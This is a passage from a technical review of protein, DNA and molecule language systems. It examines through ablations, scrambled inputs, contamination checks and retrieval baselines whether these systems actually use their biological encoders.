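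ChatNT's answers clearly depend on the DNA. Half the test sequences contain a splice donor, a site where the cell starts cutting a piece out of the RNA copy of a gene. Scrambling a sequence probably destroys this site, so "No" may become the right answer. A system that correctly answered "No" every time would score 50% against the original labels. The scrambling test also can't show whether the Nucleotide Transformer's training helped, because scrambling changes the input to an untrained encoder just as much.

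BioReason changed its answer to 101 of the 1,449 questions after scrambling, but about as many answers became right as became wrong. Removing the gene's name from the prompt hurt performance the most. Fang and colleagues then combined the DNA embedding from one case with the gene and pathway text from another, and the predicted disease matched the text 97.9% of the time. BioReason's developers had not released their trained models, so these results come from versions that another team trained.

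BioReason-Pro's prompt includes the output of GO-GPT, a separate model that predicts the same kind of function terms as BioReason-Pro. When the sources disagreed, the final answer matched GO-GPT in 99.7% of cases. Scrambling the protein changed the list of functions for 46.8% of proteins, but on average the old and new lists shared 89% of the terms that appeared in either.

For 91 proteins that received their annotations after BioReason-Pro's release, the scores were 0.685 with the original sequence and 0.682 with the scrambled one, so the encoder again made almost no difference. The lower overall score suggests that results on the main test set of 14,102 human proteins overstate the system's performance, perhaps because training covered many of those proteins, although newly annotated proteins may also be harder.

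Some systems rely on the encoder even when the prompt contains conflicting text. Prot2Text-V2 writes descriptions of proteins from ESM2 embeddings, and its prompt can also contain the protein's name and organism. Without that text, scrambling the sequence lowered the similarity between the generated and reference descriptions by 0.177. When the researchers paired one protein's embedding with another's name, the description matched the embedding in 97.0% of cases. The output of CellWhisperer, a system for single-cell gene activity data, also matched the encoder rather than conflicting text in 96.1% of cases. These systems differ in training, task and type of text, so the comparison can't show why some rely on the encoder and others don't.

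Scrambling is also a slightly lenient test because it preserves the sequence's length and composition. A system that used the embedding only for those two features would perform equally well on scrambled sequences. The tests with conflicting inputs avoid this problem because every embedding and text in them comes from a real object.

### Was there anything in the embedding to use?

Scrambling may have no effect because the encoder had nothing to add. This is largely true for BioReason, where the text alone determines the answer to 1,284 of the 1,449 questions. The same text could go with more than one disease in only the other 165, so a model gains almost nothing on this test by reading the DNA.

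On those 165 questions, a predictor that used only the text got 70.8% right, and a linear probe on Evo2's embeddings got 73.6%. The difference is about five questions, too few to show that the DNA embedding is better. Much of the probe's accuracy also came from the 98 questions about one gene, PRNP. It got 85.5% of those right, which implies about 56% on the rest.

The evidence about BioReason-Pro is stronger. Fang and colleagues picked 540 proteins from 140 families in which some members have a property and others don't, so the family annotation in the prompt couldn't give the answer. The table shows the AUROC within families.

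| Property | Probe on ESM3 | Probe after the connector | BioReason-Pro's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Transport to a particular organelle | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| DNA binding | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

For DNA binding, the probe after the connector put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 26% for BioReason-Pro. DNA binding was easy to read from the vectors the language model received, but the model didn't make full use of them. For the other two properties, its answers were about as good as the probes'. GO-GPT's predictions could have supplied those answers, so they may not have come from ESM3.

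### More training and longer reasoning

Training for both systems had two stages. The first taught the language model to imitate worked examples, and the second used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes this training as a way to ensure that BioReason understands the underlying biophysics rather than memorising patterns.

The measurements don't support that description. Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.7% with the right DNA and from 81.4% to 84.7% with scrambled DNA, so the small benefit of the right DNA disappeared. For BioReason-Pro, F_max rose from 0.829 to 0.855 with the right protein and from 0.833 to 0.856 with a scrambled one. Across 42 versions of BioReason with different sizes and training settings, the more accurate ones didn't consistently benefit more from the DNA.

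BioReason's written reasoning begins by naming the change in the DNA. On 145 held-out questions, the version trained with reinforcement learning always gave this change as a T replaced by a C, even when the researchers scrambled the DNA. It was right for 7.2% of the cases in which one base replaced another. A reader who saw only one explanation could not tell that the first step was always the same.

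BioReason-Pro's reasoning has a different fault. The researchers examined 53 cases in which the family annotation pointed to a property that GO-GPT had not predicted. In 23 of them, the reasoning paraphrased the property but the final list left it out. The reasoning and the answer apparently drew on different parts of the prompt.

Fang and colleagues also tried to make BioReason rely more on its encoder, Evo2, by training it to name the changed bases as well as the disease. It named the bases correctly 67.1% of the time with the right DNA and 12.2% with scrambled DNA, so this part of the answer now depended on Evo2. But BioReason made little use of the changed bases to predict the disease, since scrambling the DNA lowered the accuracy of those predictions by only 2.1 points.

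Even the system's ability to name the bases barely extended to new genomes. The held-out questions had made the method look far more general than it was, because 135 of the 145 involved genomes that had also appeared in training. In a larger set, the system named the bases correctly for 69.1% of questions about familiar genomes and 14.8% of questions about new ones. Always giving the most common change would have scored 11.1%.

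### Why Calpha needs an ablation

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report I*, describe Calpha, a version of the chat model Qwen3.5-9B that can also output the three-dimensional structure of a protein. For each amino acid i, Qwen receives the vector

uᵢ = aᵢ + g · m(hᵢ).

Here aᵢ is a learned vector for the amino acid's letter, hᵢ stands for ESM2's vectors at that position, m is a small network, and g is a learned gate. The gate starts at zero, so Qwen receives only the letters at the start of training.

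ESM2 computed hᵢ from the same letters, so the second term adds the results of ESM2's computation but no new information. Training also adjusted all nine billion of Qwen's parameters, so Qwen could in principle have learned to interpret the letters without help, with g staying near zero. Or ESM2 could have supplied nearly all of the interpretation. A high score wouldn't show which happened. The score could also depend heavily on a third model, SimpleFold, which had already learned a lot about protein structures and turns Qwen's internal states into coordinates.

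The closest thing to the necessary ablation is a set of runs in which the same small version of SimpleFold was trained on different inputs. The metric is the TM-score, which compares a predicted structure with the known one. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a random chain about 0.15.

| Input to SimpleFold | TM-score on 334 proteins |
|---|---|
| The letters | 0.346 |
| States of the original Qwen, given the letters | 0.347 |
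| States of the protein-trained Qwen, given letters and ESM2's vectors | 0.712 |
| ESM2's vectors directly | 0.789 |

The original Qwen contributed nothing beyond the letters. The jump from 0.347 to 0.712 is hard to interpret, though, because Qwen received protein training and ESM2's vectors at the same time. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues started training Qwen on the same data without ESM2, but they stopped the run early. It scored 0.26 to 0.32, compared with 0.37 to 0.57 for the main run after the same number of steps. They call this suggestive, which seems right, since a system without ESM2 might learn more slowly and still catch up.

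In another experiment, ESM2's vectors went through a trained connector into a Qwen model without protein training, which scored 0.476. This shows that the encoder's information can pass through an ordinary language model, but the run used a larger SimpleFold, so its score isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

The last row is evidence against crediting the language model with the folding, because SimpleFold did better with ESM2's vectors than with Qwen's states. With the larger SimpleFold used in the final system, Calpha scored 0.808 on these proteins and a direct link from ESM2 to SimpleFold scored 0.822. That difference could be chance, but on a second set Calpha scored clearly lower, at 0.635 against 0.682. Protein training also lowered accuracy on 350 general exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

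All of these scores concern folding, so they don't show whether ESM2 contributes to Calpha's written answers. Testing that would require a separate run without the encoder.

*Prot2Chat* (2025) reports that a protein chat system gave worse answers when trained on sequence text alone than when trained on sequence and structure together. The researchers conclude that language models struggle to interpret sequences written as text. They also found that the best results required fine-tuning the language model as well as training the connecting layers. The better answers with structure suggest that the extra input helped, but only a shuffled control could show whether its content mattered.

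### PepLLM and the plain classifier

*PepLLM* (Qian, Tu and Xu, 2026) is trained to describe how a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, binds to a protein. Its prompt leaves out the amino-acid letters, which removes one source of doubt. ESM2 computes a vector for each amino acid in both chains, a small network converts the vectors, and Llama 3.1 8B writes a structured record with labels for five properties, such as how deeply the peptide sits in the protein. Training adjusts small additions to the language model's layers, so the language model is not frozen.

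A plain classifier trained on the average of ESM2's vectors, without Llama, got 54.21% of the labels right on average, compared with 52.26% for PepLLM. PepLLM led by less than two points on three of the five properties. The test set has about 1,800 examples, so leads of that size could be due to chance. On hydrophobicity, the classifier led by almost ten points, 62.10% to 52.26%.

Llama therefore added no accuracy overall, although it produced the labels and several counts in a single record. Qian and colleagues reasonably present that flexibility as the system's main advantage, but it isn't evidence that Llama reasons about the binding. After one pass through the training data, every record already had a valid format but average accuracy was 49.14%, so the format was much easier to learn than the content.

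The study doesn't test the model with another protein's embeddings or report how often the most common label would be right. Without those figures, it is hard to know how much of the 52% depends on the protein and the peptide. The split between training and test data is better than most because the researchers grouped proteins by similarity and kept each group within one set, although similar peptides could still appear in both.

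### New proteins and contamination

*LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,800 four-option questions on proteins that the UniProt database first released after 1 January 2025, to try to avoid proteins that language models had already read about. The questions cover twelve subjects, including the reaction an enzyme catalyses, its location in the cell and the acidity at which it works best.

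To measure the effect of familiarity, they asked the same kinds of question about proteins released in 2020. They did this for five language models and the five subjects on which the models had done worst.

| Model | Proteins from 2020 | Proteins from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.0% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.1% | 35.3% |
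| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 32.6% |

GPT-5's score on the standard classes of enzyme fell from 65.5% on older proteins to 24.0% on new ones, about the level of guessing. The drop is so large that memory of the older proteins is a likely cause. But part of the drop comes from choosing the subjects with the lowest scores on new proteins. Those scores are partly low by chance, which a second set of questions would not repeat. Recently discovered proteins may also be less typical than those that biologists studied first.

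A new protein can still belong to a familiar family. In one of the paper's examples, a model uses a short, well-known pattern of letters to classify the protein as a peptidyl-tRNA hydrolase, then picks the reaction this family catalyses. New proteins also don't stay new, since the training data of a 2026 language model may include proteins from early 2025. Rong and colleagues built an automatic process for adding newer ones.

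The five models in this comparison read amino-acid letters as text and have no protein encoder. For a bridged model, the release date would have to be after the encoder, the connector and the language model were all trained. The comparison between 2020 and 2025 included no specialised protein system, so the size of the effect for such systems is unknown.

Three specialised systems answered the main set of questions. Evolla, a protein chat model with an attached encoder, got 22.98% right, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-5 got 60.49% with the sequence alone. None of Evolla's answers followed the format that the prompt required, so its low score doesn't show that its encoder contains nothing useful. After the researchers added one worked example, at most 35.5% of its answers on any subject followed the format, and accuracy was 23.21%.

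EvoLlama, another of the three, shows how much the answer format can affect measured accuracy. With one worked example, nearly all its answers followed the format and its accuracy rose from 24.26% to 30.00%. Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters would avoid formatting errors, because the system would not have to write out an answer.

### Copying from the most similar protein

Most new proteins have relatives that biologists have already described. A simple baseline for any bridged model is therefore to search a database for the most similar protein and copy its description. This needs no language model, and a bridged model can beat it only by using something other than similarity to a known protein. *QProtFuse* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which this kind of retrieval could outperform language models built for proteins. That study also proposed searching by both sequence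 similarity and ESM embeddings.

The Calpha experiments show how much a retrieval baseline can change how a score should be interpreted. On 200 recent structures, Calpha's TM-score was 0.900, while copying the nearest training structure scored 0.844. All but 16 of these proteins had a relative in the pool of known structures. On the second test set, where 70 of 155 targets had no such relative, Calpha scored 0.635 and copying only 0.469. Calpha's lower score is more impressive because it beat copying by 0.166 on the second set, compared with 0.056 on the first.

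Retrieved proteins can also serve as examples in a prompt. In *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave frozen language models a protein's sequence along with questions and answers about related proteins. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the words an answer shares with a reference in the same order. On a set of protein descriptions, GPT-4o scored 18.29 without examples and 35.53 with them. Two language models trained on protein data, BioT5+ and ProLLaMA, scored 9.97 and 12.77.

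Much of retrieval's apparent advantage over specialised training seems to come from wording. Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, scored 18.45 with no examples, more than either specialised model. This is probably because it writes in a style closer to the references, since it is unlikely to know more about proteins than the specialised models do.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the examples only by how similar their text was to the question, ignoring the protein sequence, and GPT-4o still scored 32.59. So about five-sixths of the improvement didn't require finding a related protein. Choosing by sequence similarity alone gave 27.72. People with research experience in biology preferred the answers produced with examples in most comparisons, which suggests that some of the improvement was real, but they compared only 48 cases.

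BioT5+ and ProLLaMA have no attached encoder, so these results are weak evidence about bridged models. The results better support including retrieval in every comparison and scoring facts instead of word overlap. The retrieval examples should also exclude the test proteins, which is easy to overlook when both come from Swiss-Prot, as they partly do here.

*Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering* (2026) describes a weakness of retrieval, arguing that searching a fixed, curated collection covers too few proteins and works poorly for unfamiliar ones. A fair test would group the test proteins by their similarity to the nearest described protein and compare retrieval with the bridged model in each group. Even if the bridged model does better only on proteins without close relatives, it is still doing something that copying existing descriptions can't.

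Putting embeddings into the examples instead of sequences has worked less well. *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?*, whose molecule results came up earlier, also tried this with proteins. With ESM2's embeddings, the results were close to guessing. The researchers' explanation is that the embeddings were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

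A similarity of 0.98 doesn't mean that the proteins are indistinguishable. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector c and an individual vector d, where the individual vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to c and to one another. The similarity between two embeddings is then

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖d‖²).

If this is 0.98, the individual part still has about 14% of the embedding's length. A trained connector can subtract the shared part and enlarge the rest, as the LIP connectors do when they rescale each number. The result is therefore a reason to train a connector, or at least to subtract the average embedding first, but it is poor evidence about what ESM2 has learned.

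### A molecule as text and as a graph

Chemistry systems often receive the same molecule in two forms, a SMILES string and a molecular graph. A SMILES string writes the molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is "CCO", for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms left out. A molecular graph has a point for each atom and a line for each bond. An ordinary program can convert either form into the other, so a graph encoder gets no information about the molecule's atoms and bonds that the SMILES string lacks. A molecular formula is much less specific. C₂H₆O describes both ethanol and dimethyl ether, whose SMILES string is "COC".

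The graph can still be easier to use. In the SMILES string for benzene, "c1ccccc1", the two 1s mark a bond between the first and last atoms, which closes the ring. In a large drug molecule, two bonded atoms may be dozens of characters apart. The language model has to infer such bonds from the text, whereas a graph encoder receives them directly. The encoder is useful if the language model no longer has to infer them.

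Because the graph and the text contain overlapping information, removing one can mislead whether or not the score changes. If the score stays the same without the graph, the system may never have used the graph, or it may have used it and switched to the text when the graph was removed. If the score is higher with the graph, the improvement may come from the extra parameters added with it. The invented results below show how to tell these explanations apart.

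| Run (invented results) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with SMILES only | 74% |
| Trained and tested with the graph only | 70% |
| Trained and tested with both | 78% |
| Trained with both, tested with another molecule's graph | 77% |

Adding the graph raised accuracy by four points, but giving the system the wrong graph lowered it by only one. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having the right graph at test time. A paper that reported only the first and third rows would overstate the graph encoder's contribution.

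Published ablations differ on how much the graph matters. Adding it helped in Mol-LLaMA, a molecular language model, and in a 2026 system with an entropy-guided connector. In a 2025 study, plain atom embeddings did as well as connecting layers designed for graphs. These results can all be right, since the first two concern adding the graph as an input and the third concerns how best to process it. But if plain atom embeddings are enough, a gain credited to "the graph" may come less from the bonds than the word suggests. For chemistry systems, simple fingerprints also belong in the table, because they did so well against pretrained encoders in the comparison by Praski and colleagues.

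Ordinary training does little to make a language model use the graph. The loss depends only on the answer, so if the SMILES string is easier to use, training can reach a low loss without the encoder. One remedy is to leave the string out of some training examples, so that the graph is the only source of the molecule's structure. Another is to give the system both the right graph and an altered one, and reward it for assigning the correct answer a higher probability with the right graph. Fang and colleagues propose a similar reward for biological systems, based on correct responses to changed inputs.

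Both remedies need testing on the task itself. A system could learn to detect that a graph doesn't match its SMILES string and still base every answer on the string. BioReason's extra training on changed bases had a similar result.

### The protein and DNA systems side by side

In the table, "not given" marks points that the evaluations described above leave open. The systems' own papers may answer some of them.

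| System | Language model frozen? | Text about the object in the prompt | Encoder removed or replaced? | Separation of test objects | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatNT | Not given | None | Yes, scrambled DNA: 98.8% to 50.2% on splice donors | Not given | Facts |
| BioReason | No | Chromosome, gene, pathway | Yes, scrambled DNA: no change at 84.7% | Weak: 135 of 145 held-out questions used familiar genomes | Facts |
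| BioReason-Pro | No | Predicted functions, family, organism | Yes, scrambled protein: 0.855 to 0.856 | By date, for 91 proteins | Facts |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Not given | Name and organism | Yes, scrambled protein: down 0.177 without the text | Not given | Similarity to a reference description |
| Evolla | Not given | Not given | Not given | By date, in LiveProteinBench | Facts, but no answer had the required format |
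| PepLLM | No | None | No, but a classifier without Llama scored 54.21% against 52.26% | By protein similarity | Facts |
| Calpha | No | Amino-acid letters | Only in a run that stopped early | By similarity, for one of three test sets | Accuracy of the structure, not of answers in words |
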